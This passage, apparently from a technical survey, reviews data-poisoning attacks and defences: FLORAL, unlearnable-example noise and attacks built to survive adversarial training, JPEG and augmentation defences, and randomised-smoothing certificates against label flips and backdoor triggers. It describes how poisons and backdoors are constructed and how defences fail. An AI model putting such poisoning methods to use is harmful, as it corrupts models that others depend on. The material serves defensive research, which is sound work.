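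Letting an opponent choose the training weights can increase a planted point's influence. In the example of ten sensor readings, nine are 10 and a planted one is 1,000. Ordinary training gives each reading a weight of 0.1 and returns 109. If the opponent may double any weight, it gives the planted reading 0.2, and the estimate becomes $0.2\times1{,}000+0.8\times10=208$. If it may put all the weight on one reading, the estimate is 505, halfway between the two values. A trimmed loss minimises over the weights instead of maximising, so it gives the planted reading a weight of zero and returns 10. A badly fitting point may be a rare honest case or a planted one, and neither method distinguishes the two, so the defender has to decide which is the greater worry.

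Min-max training also fails to correct for the outlier when the opponent can move points. If each reading may move by at most 1, it returns 108.2, because it prepares the model for small changes and the planted reading is a large change.

### FLORAL

Bal and colleagues considered the plain min-max formula for label flips and rejected it. Under the hinge loss, flipping a label turns a margin of $t$ into $-t$, so the opponent would always flip the points furthest from the boundary. They regard those flips as easy to spot and not the most harmful. A real attacker cares about the number of mistakes, and the hinge loss is only an upper bound on that number. There are also too many possible sets of flips to search.

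Their defence, FLORAL, is instead a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is an SVM. It classifies an input by a weighted vote of the training points, where point $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and a cap $C$. The follower flips the labels of points with large weights, because those points do most to shape the boundary. The game is not zero-sum, since the follower maximises the total weight of the flipped points and not the SVM's loss. Each round has four steps:

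1. Take the $B$ training points with the largest weights.
2. Pick $k$ of them at random and flip their labels.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights, using the flipped labels.
4. Move the weights to the nearest values that lie between 0 and $C$ and have equal totals in the two classes.

If the training set already contains flipped labels, FLORAL's follower sometimes flips them back. An SVM gives the maximum weight to points it cannot fit, and these often include mislabelled points. In one test, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

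Bal and colleagues prove that the weights converge to an equilibrium of the game if they start close enough to it and the steps are small enough. Convergence from any starting point requires a further condition, roughly that label flips move the weights only a little. The proofs assume a follower that always flips the $k$ heaviest points, whereas the algorithm picks $k$ at random from a larger group. The proofs also do not cover accuracy at the equilibrium, so FLORAL has no certificate.

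In the half-moon test, the accuracies of FLORAL and the plain SVM were within a percentage point of each other with up to 10% of the labels flipped. At flip rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, FLORAL reached 91.7%, 86.5% and 76.8%, about nine points ahead of the SVM at the first two rates and five at the third. A neural network adversarially trained against changed inputs did almost as well as FLORAL at 20%, with 85.3%, but fell to 65.5% at 25%. Bal and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and report results for the best one, which a defender could not have identified without clean test labels. The best value was larger for heavily poisoned data than for clean data.

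The half-moon attack flipped the labels of distant points, so FLORAL had not trained against that exact attack. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attacker used FLORAL's own rule to choose which labels to flip. With a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored 83.0% and the plain SVM 74.1%, but a filter that clusters the data and discards misfits scored 82.2%.

FLORAL can also replace the last layer of a larger model. On the film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL trained on RoBERTa features reached 86.4%. This was only 0.6 points more than the plain SVM on the same features, so most of FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa itself comes from the SVM, not the game. The paper's description suggests that the features came from fine-tuning on clean labels. If so, both SVMs also had an advantage that a defender with only poisoned labels would lack.

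### Datasets altered at every point

The other threat called an "availability attack" is a slight change to every training input. It appears mostly in papers on image models. The labels stay correct, and the person who alters the images is often their owner. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed that people could alter their photographs this way before posting them, so that nobody could train a useful model on them. The "defender" in these papers is therefore often the data owner, and a robust training method may let someone train on the images against the owner's wishes, though the same method also protects a developer whose supplier has sabotaged a dataset.

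Huang and colleagues compute a small change $s_i$ for each image by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|s_i\|_\infty\le\delta}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i+s_i,\,y_i)$$

The program alternates between training a network briefly and adjusting the images to make them easier for it. Both steps lower the loss, and they repeat until the network makes almost no errors. A network trained on the adjusted images has little left to learn. The limit $\delta$ was 8/255, so no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice.

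On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network had 94.77% accuracy after training on the original images and 19.93% after training on the altered ones. The changes also lowered the accuracy of other network designs. In a face recognition test, noise was added to the photographs of 50 people but not to those of 10,525 others. The model recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

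Trimming gives no protection here because there is no unaltered majority to keep, and it could do harm. Altered images are easy to fit, so if a few clean images remain, they have the highest losses and a trimmed loss would drop them first. Voting among models trained on different subsets also fails because every subset consists of altered images.

The attack usually has to alter the whole dataset to work. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.85%, slightly more than the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested three newer attacks and found accuracies of 75.6% to 84.2% with only 5% of the images clean. A developer with even a small trusted dataset should therefore use it. But *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack designed for partly altered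 datasets and reports that adding 20% clean data does not defeat it.

### The shortcut account

The usual explanation is that the changes create a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is missing or misleading elsewhere. The clearest case is adding the same noise to every image in a class. A network can learn ten noise patterns, one per class, much more easily than it can learn what birds and lorries look like.

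*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a model in which the effect can be calculated. Each input has one strong feature, with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, with averages of 0.01 and −0.01. Within each class, every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier weights each feature by its average and is right 92% of the time.

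An attacker now shifts every weak feature by 0.02 towards the wrong class. The shift is too small to notice in any single feature, but it reverses the sign of every weak feature's average. The best classifier for the altered data therefore reverses the weights on those features, and it is right only 50% of the time on clean data. With 20,000 weak features, it is right only 28% of the time. If the attacker instead shifts the weak features towards the right class, they become three times as informative in training as they really are. The classifier then relies on them too much, but its accuracy only falls from 92% to 90%.

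Both kinds of shift work on real networks. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) uses the misleading kind. Its explanation, that the changes contain useful features for the wrong class, matches the calculation. Huang and colleagues' noise is the helpful kind, and it damages networks far more than the linear model suggests. Tao and colleagues point to evidence that networks tend to rely on a few easy features and ignore others that are just as predictive.

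### Why adversarial training helps

If the attacker moved each clean input $x_i$ by at most $\delta$ to produce $\tilde x_i$, then $x_i$ lies within $\delta$ of $\tilde x_i$. An opponent searching that neighbourhood could always pick $x_i$ itself, so for any model

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|s\|\le\delta}\ \ell(\theta;\,\tilde x_i+s,\,y_i)$$

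Adversarial training on the altered data minimises the right side. Tao and colleagues prove the bound for whole distributions, taking the worst case over every distribution that an opponent can reach by moving points no further than $\delta$. Minimising this worst case is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation, but the opponent cannot give any point extra weight.

In the model with weak features, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse any weak feature in the poisoned data. The best robust classifier therefore uses only the strong feature, and its accuracy is 84% however many weak features there are. That is much better than 50% but worse than the 92% achievable with clean data, because the classifier ignores weak features that were informative before the attack. If the attacker had strengthened the weak features instead, the robust classifier would recover almost exactly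 the right weights.

The main experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and limited both the attacker's and the defender's perturbations to 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, and its third column gives the results when Tao and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size during training.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
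|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Misleading, different for each image | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Helpful, different for each image | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Misleading, same for a whole class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Helpful, same for a whole class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random pattern, same for a whole class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the effect of these attacks, at a price of more than nine percentage points on clean data. Random noise hardly helped, and the linear case suggests why. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a classifier weights them equally, random changes mostly cancel, and the worst change within the limit moves the score 96 times as far as a typical random one. (Noise can still support a certificate when the defender combines it with voting over many models, as a later section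 explains.)

The bound requires correct labels and a budget at least as large as the attacker's. Gradient steps may miss the worst change, so the loss a developer measures during training can be lower than the right side of the inequality and is not a certificate. The bound is also useful only if training can make the worst-case loss small.

Choosing the budget also means choosing which changes to allow. Tao and colleagues tested images that pair a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where ordinary training uses only the digit. When they replaced the digits at random, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell to 49.1%, about the same as guessing between two classes. Adversarial training with one limit for the whole image, which earlier researchers had tried, gave 51.6%. Because Tao and colleagues knew the shortcut was in the digit, they could allow unlimited changes to the digit but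 none to the photograph during adversarial training, which raised accuracy to 91.2%.

### Attacks that survive it

Attackers soon began to design changes to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) observes that an opponent can still raise the loss on the images of Huang and colleagues, which gives the network something to learn. Its attack therefore minimises the loss that remains after the opponent has made its worst change. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this attack and a similar one work only if the defender's budget is less than half the attacker's.

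*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) reports that an attack called EntF works even when the attacker and defender have equal perturbation budgets. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes a network's representation of each image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. The classes then share features, so the attack doesn't depend on a shortcut surviving adversarial training. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31%, as much as discarding 83% of the training data. The bound of Tao and colleagues still holds, in that the clean loss is no higher than the worst-case loss, but EntF keeps the worst-case loss high.

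Adversarial training also fails to recover full accuracy against more recent attacks. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), it reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below the accuracy from training on the original images. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* introduces another attack and reports strong effects at both small and large defence budgets.

### Compression and augmentation

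Simple image processing can defend better than adversarial training with far less compute. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine attacks against a range of defences under the same training conditions. The table shows results for five of the attacks, each applied to every CIFAR-10 training image, using ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defence | MixUp | Blur | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
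|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 20.78% | 31.14% | 14.71% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 82.51% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.47% | 43.07% | 21.80% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 77.46% |
| Neural tangent attack | 22.76% | 20.59% | 19.95% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 69.70% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 6.27% | 15.46% | 7.88% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 79.92% |
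| One Pixel Shortcut | 14.69% | 49.27% | 13.38% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 14.95% |

Common augmentations such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images, gave little protection. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, beat adversarial training on six of the nine attacks and came within two percentage points on the other three. One Pixel Shortcut defeated adversarial training completely. It changes a single pixel in each image by a large amount, which falls outside a training budget that allows only small changes to each pixel.

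UEraser-Max, the best defence overall, is also a min-max method. It makes several copies of each image with heavily distorted colours and shapes, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It maximises the loss over these transformations instead of small pixel changes, so the bound of Tao and colleagues does not apply, but the transformations can destroy shortcuts that lie outside a pixel budget. It did much worse on 100 classes from ImageNet, where it reached 44.07% against error-minimising noise, compared with 31.73% for JPEG.

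None of these transformations comes with a guarantee. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) warn that data owners can design noise to withstand a short, known list of transformations. They instead train a network on the altered images until it depends on the shortcut, then use gradients to find combinations of up to 18 transformations that raise this network's loss, with a penalty for changing the image too much. A transformation that raises the loss has probably damaged the shortcut.

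Using these combinations in ordinary training left accuracy near 25%, because some of the sampled transformations did not remove enough of the shortcut. Dang and colleagues had to add UEraser's rule of training on the worst of several copies. With ResNet-18, accuracy then reached 80.0% against error-minimising noise, compared with 77.29% for transformations picked at random from the same list. Qin and colleagues reported 93.61% for UEraser-Max, though under different training conditions. Random picks did better than the learned ones against two attacks not used in the search, so a defender who does not know the attack in advance may gain nothing from searching.

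Nearly all these figures come from networks trained from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples, so a developer who starts from a network pretrained on clean images may need less protection than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

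## Smoothing over randomly flipped labels

Random noise barely helped the networks that Tao and colleagues trained on altered images. Randomised smoothing makes noise more useful by repeating the whole training procedure with fresh noise each time and taking a majority vote over the predictions. An attacker who makes a small change to the training data can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a clear majority proves that the prediction would have been the same without the attack. Unlike Sever's guarantee, this proof needs no assumptions about the clean data.

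### From test inputs to training labels

Researchers first used randomised smoothing against attackers who alter the inputs of a trained model. To classify an image, the defender makes many noisy copies of it, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. Their proof borrowed from differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms whose output distribution changes little when one data point changes. According to Rose and Oprea, the bound from that proof was loose, Li and colleagues tightened it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the best possible one in 2019.

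Their result is easiest to state for two classes. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies receives the winning label. The prediction then stays the same as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the distance is about 1.16. The worst case is a model with a flat boundary that the attacker approaches head-on. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, and the attacker has to cover that whole distance to bring the vote down to 50%. No other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed sooner.

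The proof relies only on the model's vote share, so the smoothed function need not be a trained classifier. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) treat training and prediction as one function that takes a training set and a test input and returns a label. Poisoning the training set alters an input to this function, and the defender can add noise to that input, in this case by randomising the labels. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability $q$, trains a model on the result, classifies the test input, and repeats until the majority is clear. Earlier guarantees against poisoning covered average error, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe theirs as the first pointwise certificate against any kind of data poisoning.

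### Deriving the certificate

Randomly flipping a set of training labels produces a probability distribution over possible labellings. If two sets of labels for the same training inputs differ in $r$ places, their distributions overlap more as the noise increases, so the vote can differ less between them.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Where the two sets disagree on a label, the first distribution produces one value with probability $1-q$ and the other with probability $q$, and the second distribution has these probabilities reversed. The divergence for that label is therefore

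$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} + q\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Labels on which the two sets agree contribute nothing. Because the flips are independent, the divergences add up, and the total is $r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$.

The other half of the derivation asks how large the divergence must be before the majority can change. Let $p$ be the winner's share of the vote under the first set. For the prediction to change, that share has to fall to one half or below under the second. Training a model and reading off its prediction is a way of processing the labels, and no processing can increase the divergence between two distributions. So the labellings must be at least as far apart as a fair coin is from a coin that lands heads with probability $p$:

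$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{p}+\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

If $r$ flips produce less divergence than this, they cannot change the prediction. Solving for $r$ gives the certificate:

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

As with replaced points, a certificate that the defender computes on poisoned labels also covers the clean ones.

The amount of noise makes a large difference. If 99% of the votes agree, the formula gives these numbers:

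| Flip probability $q$ | Adversarial flips certified at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 19 |
| 0.45 | 80 |

But 99% agreement is much harder to reach when $q$ is 0.45, because nearly half the labels in every noisy copy are wrong.

Having more classes also weakens the certificate. With $K$ classes, a flipped label changes to one of the other $K-1$ at random, and each adversarial flip adds a divergence of

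$$\left(1-\frac{Kq}{K-1}\right)\log\frac{(1-q)(K-1)}{q}$$

With ten classes, $q=0.3$ and 99% of the votes, the certified number of flips drops from four to zero. Noise produces the attacker's chosen wrong label only one time in 30, so it hides the attacker's flips less well.

A simple example is a learner that ignores its inputs and predicts whichever label is more common among its 101 training emails, all labelled spam. An attacker has to flip 51 labels to change the prediction, so the true robustness is 50 flips. With $q=0.3$, random noise flips 51 or more labels in about 13 of every million noisy copies, and the formula certifies 14 flips. With $q=0.0001$, the probability of 51 or more random flips is about $2\times10^{-175}$, and the formula certifies 21.

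Both numbers are well below 50 because the KL bound is loose. Rosenfeld and colleagues also adapt a tight bound that Guang-He Lee and colleagues developed in 2019 for discrete data. This bound is computed for the worst possible distribution of votes over the labellings, given $p$. At the same vote share, it certifies about twice as many flips as the KL bound, and it gives 43 for the 101 emails at $q=0.0001$. It can take a lot of computation, but the defender needs to compute it only once for each value of $r$.

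### Finding the vote share without sampling

Defenders who use smoothing normally estimate $p$ from a sample of models. Rose and Oprea, for example, train 10,000 models for MNIST and accept a 0.1% risk of overstating the majority. If all 10,000 agreed on an input, the defender could conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.9993. By the formula above, that certifies eight flips at $q=0.3$ and none at $q=0.0001$. Certifying 23 flips at $q=0.0001$, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, requires $1-p$ to be near $10^{-185}$, which would take far too many samples to establish.

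Their solution was to choose a learner simple enough for the defender to bound $p$ by calculation. It converts each input into a fixed list of features and fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares. The score of a test input $x$ is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha = X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}h(x)^\top$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features of one training point, $h(x)$ holds those of the test input, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The model predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. Because α does not depend on the labels, we can compute the score after flipping labels without retraining. In the email example, every $\alpha_i$ would be 1/101.

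What remains is to bound the probability that random flips push the score across one half. For an input that the model puts in class 1, the Chernoff inequality gives

$$1-p \;\le\; \min_{t>0}\ e^{t/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i\tilde y_i}\big]$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the noisy label. Whenever the noisy score is one half or less, $e^{t(1/2-\text{score})}$ is at least 1, so the probability of this happening cannot exceed the average of that quantity. Because the flips are independent, the average splits into one factor per label. A label of 1 contributes $q+(1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}$ and a label of 0 contributes $(1-q)+q\,e^{-t\alpha_i}$.

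The full procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the features and the matrix $X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$ once.
2. For each test input, multiply that matrix by the input's features to get α.
3. Find the $t$ that minimises the bound. The logarithm of the bound is convex in $t$, so a standard numerical method finds the minimum quickly.
4. Predict class 1 if the best $t$ is positive or zero and class 0 if it is negative, since a negative $t$ gives the corresponding bound for class 0.
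5. Put the resulting bound on $p$ into the certificate and round down.

If the bound is too weak to show that either class has a majority, the model still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips. Nothing in the procedure is random, so an unlucky sample cannot produce a false certificate. Each prediction takes time proportional to the number of training points, and Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed no difference in speed from running a neural network on most of their datasets. With more than two classes, the program makes the same calculation for every pair of classes.

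The Chernoff bound reduces the certified robustness when there is a lot of noise. In the email example, it lowers the KL certificate from 14 flips to 10 at $q=0.3$, but leaves it at 21 at $q=0.0001$.

### The Dogfish test

Dogfish contains 1,800 training and 600 test photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues extracted features from these photographs with a ResNet-50 network that they had trained on ImageNet without any dogs or fish. For comparison, they attacked an undefended model that amounted to logistic regression on a network's features. For each test image, they looked for the fewest label flips that would change the prediction, choosing labels by their estimated effect on that image. They could change more than 99% of the undefended predictions with at most 23 flips each. With $q=0.0001$, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at 23 flips on 81.3%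 of the test images, and at 100 flips (5.6% of the training set) on 51.7%.

Like any count of pointwise certificates, these numbers understate what the classifier can withstand in an availability attack.

The test says less about the value of noise than it seems to. At $q=0.0001$, the probability that no label flips at all is $0.9999^{1800}$, or 84%. The unaltered labels therefore always hold a majority of the votes by themselves, and every certified prediction is the one that plain least squares would make. So noise did not make this classifier more robust. It only supplied a way to prove how robust least squares already was, and the advantage over the undefended model must come from other differences between the two, such as the features or the penalty on large weights. (A later section describes exact certificates for label flips that need no noise.)

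### How much noise to use

Much higher values of $q$ are practical on an easier task. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, using 13,007 training images and 50 features from a network trained on the other eight digits. Accuracy on clean data was 94.5%, against 99.1% for an undefended network. The table shows certified accuracy for the smoothed classifiers and, in the first row, the undefended network's accuracy under actual attacks.

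| Classifier | 10 flips | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 98.2% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| $q=0.3$ | 93.2% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| $q=0.4$ | 85.7% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| $q=0.45$ | 77.7% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| $q=0.475$ | 72.6% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

The best noise level rises with the size of the attack. Of these settings, $q=0.3$ is best for budgets up to 500 flips and $q=0.475$ for 1,000 or more. At 1,000 flips, the classifier is not much better than one that always gives the same answer, which would be right about half the time. Up to 100 flips, the undefended network did better than any of the smoothed classifiers, although its figures are only upper limits. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary, and a stronger one might lower the figures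 in the first row considerably.

They also attacked the smoothed classifiers by flipping the labels that move the score furthest. On this dataset, accuracy under attack was less than ten percentage points above certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as $q$ fell. So the certificates do not understate robustness by much, at least at low noise levels.

The penalty λ matters as much as the noise. Without it, the classifier's clean accuracy on the two digits was almost 100%, but it was certified against far fewer label flips. The penalty prevents a few training labels from having large weights in a least-squares prediction, which is roughly equivalent to capping a point's influence in other methods.

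Harder datasets needed less noise. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that learns image features without labels. At $q=0.012$, the classifier was correct on half the test images with a certificate against 175 flips, which is 0.35% of the 50,000 training labels. Certified accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing up to 427 flips. At $q=0.1$, certified accuracy was lower for every number of flips they report, including 200 flips, where it was 30.2% instead of 44.9%. When a few flips can change a prediction, heavy noise brings the vote close to a tie, and no certificate is possible.

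The IMDB film reviews show why clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $q$. It was 79.11% at $q=0.01$ and 78.96% at $q=0.1$, so a defender looking only at clean accuracy would see no reason to prefer either. The certificates differed widely:

| Adversarial flips | $q=0.01$ | $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| 50 | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 48.0% | 32.6% |

At 200 flips, or 0.8% of the training set, both settings had a certified accuracy below the 50% that a classifier calling every review positive would achieve at any budget. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the features, which averaged standard numerical codes for all the words in a review, even though most of those words were irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film.

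A defender therefore has to decide on the attack budget before choosing $q$. In practice, $q$ also has a lower limit. Below $q=0.0001$, the vote shares are so close to 1 that calculating the bounds became too computationally demanding for Rosenfeld and colleagues, even with high-precision arithmetic software.

### What the certificate leaves uncovered

The proof assumes fixed features, so it applies only if an attacker cannot change them. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn against learning features from labels that may be poisoned. Features learned from the training inputs alone are safe if the attacker can change only labels, but features from a network that someone else trained are safe only if that network's training data were not poisoned.

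Good features are not always available. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered Dogfish too small for deep unsupervised learning, and simpler features learned from small image patches gave worse certificates than the ResNet-50 features. On all ten MNIST digits, where they had no other digits to learn from, they used 30 components extracted without labels. Their classifier was right on less than 60% of clean images, while even Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression reached 90% on the same task.

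The defender must also choose $q$ and λ without looking at the training labels. Otherwise, an attacker who flips labels can influence the choice, and the proof does not allow for that. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for λ includes an estimate of the noise in the labels, so their certificates strictly apply to a model retrained with the same λ, not to one retrained with a recalculated λ.

The calculation requires the final classifier to be linear in the labels. A defender could smooth a deep network's whole training run in the same way, but would have to return to sampling, with the limits on $p$ described above.

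The certificate covers only changed labels, so it gives no protection against the SpamBayes attack, which added new messages with correct labels, or against the planted records in the warfarin test. The proof also does not support Rosenfeld and colleagues' suggestion that their method defends against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. But altering an input changes $X$, and with it the weight of every training label in every prediction, which flipping a label does not do.

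Defenders can randomise features as well as labels, but extending the method directly gives weak certificates. Replacing a training example can change its label and all $d$ of its features, so a certificate must cover $d+1$ changes to cover one arbitrary replacement, or 785 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that in one test with 50 poisoned examples, this kind of smoothing had a certified accuracy of zero, while voting among models trained on random subsets reached 96.95%.

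### Later certificates for label flips

Within months, a method without random noise improved on these results. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels among many models, so each flipped label can affect only one vote. Because the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely use features learned from all the training inputs. The models can be deep networks, and the certificates, like those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, have no sampling error.

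| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Flips at which half the test images are certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed labels | At least 71.8% | 175 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 models on separate labels | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | Smoothed labels | Below 60% | Below 200 |
| MNIST | 3,000 models on separate labels | 93.9% | 645 |

Both methods used SimCLR features on CIFAR-10, so the type of features does not explain the difference in accuracy there. The ensemble needs more computation. Its 1,000 models took about 20 seconds each to train on one graphics processor, or five and a half hours in total, while label smoothing needs only one matrix calculation and a short optimisation for each test image. This kind of ensemble also cannot certify more flips than half the number of its models.

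On the 1s and 7s, a specialised version by Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flips, almost 46% of the training labels. Such a result is possible only on a task where the images separate into two groups without labels, so that the labels are needed for little more than naming the groups.

The two approaches can also work together. The usual certificate for an ensemble assumes that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a separate certificate for each model. In one version, the models are the smoothed linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues. If changing a model's vote takes at least five flips, the calculation counts five instead of one. The program then finds the set of votes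 that would overturn the majority with the fewest flips. It can do this quickly because the task reduces to a well-studied packing problem.

On CIFAR-10, this certified substantially more than the usual method when the ensemble had few or moderately many models. The advantage disappears with many models, because each has so few labels that one flip may really be enough to change its prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that one smoothed classifier trained on all the labels had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of such classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. So dividing the data can do more harm than good when the learner is already robust to label flips.

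Rose and Oprea also use random label noise as part of a more general scheme, in which each model trains on a small random subset of the data. Their method can compute tight certificates for label flips, but it must estimate the vote by training thousands of models, which the least-squares calculation avoids. In their tests against attackers who change both inputs and labels, each label kept its true value with probability 0.9. Compared with random subsets alone, adding noise helped only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea explain that an image still contains plenty of information after some noise, whereas the label is the learner's only indication of what the image shows.

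## Smoothing over noisy features and random subsets

A defender can guard against attackers who change inputs or add records by adding random noise to the training points' features, or by training each model on a random subset of the points. Feature noise alone gives a certificate that shrinks quickly as the attacker changes more points. Small random subsets give much better certificates, because most of them contain few or no poisoned points.

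### Gaussian noise on every training input

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, proposed a method that adds noise to every training input. They built it to stop backdoors, but its certificate also covers clean test inputs, so it applies to availability attacks too. It has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training point.
2. Train a model on the noisy data.
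3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are enough models, typically 1,000.
4. Run every model on the test input and return the most common answer.

Models trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also add noise to each test image. They compute this noise from a hash of the model's file, so a given model always adds the same noise. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the test noise raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80% for the smallest changes.

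The certificate treats the whole training set as one long list of numbers, so the result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived for a noisy image carries over. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the attacker moves $r$ training inputs by a distance of Δ each, the prediction stays the same as long as

$$\sqrt{r}\,\Delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

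With σ at 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the right side is 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1. The certificate covers a change of that size to one image but not to two, because the combined length would be $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. To cover 100 such images, σ would have to be at least 4.3, which is more than four times the difference between black and white. A model could learn very little from images that noisy.

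The square root appears because the proof must cover learners that combine faint evidence from all the changed images. The combined signal grows with $r$ but its noise grows only with $\sqrt r$, so more changes make the attack easier for such a learner to detect.

The experiments avoided this problem by using few training images and small triggers. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, with triggers of length 0.1. At that length, with σ at 0.5, a vote of 99 to 1 would certify a prediction against changes to 135 images, more than the MNIST models trained on. The noise reduced accuracy on clean images by almost nothing on MNIST and by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, about 24% of the test images whose triggers had fooled an ordinary model received a correct and certified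 prediction.

Others were less impressed by additive noise. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) concluded that it was of limited use against backdoors. Levine and Feizi pointed out that Weber and colleagues' largest reported certificate for the 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s covered a change of only 2 pixels in length, measured over the whole training set.

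RAB gives no protection against label flips either, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot handle slight changes to every image. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, and over 50,000 images the combined length is 389. Even with a vote of 99 to 1, σ would have to exceed 167 to cover a change that large.

### Voting over random bags

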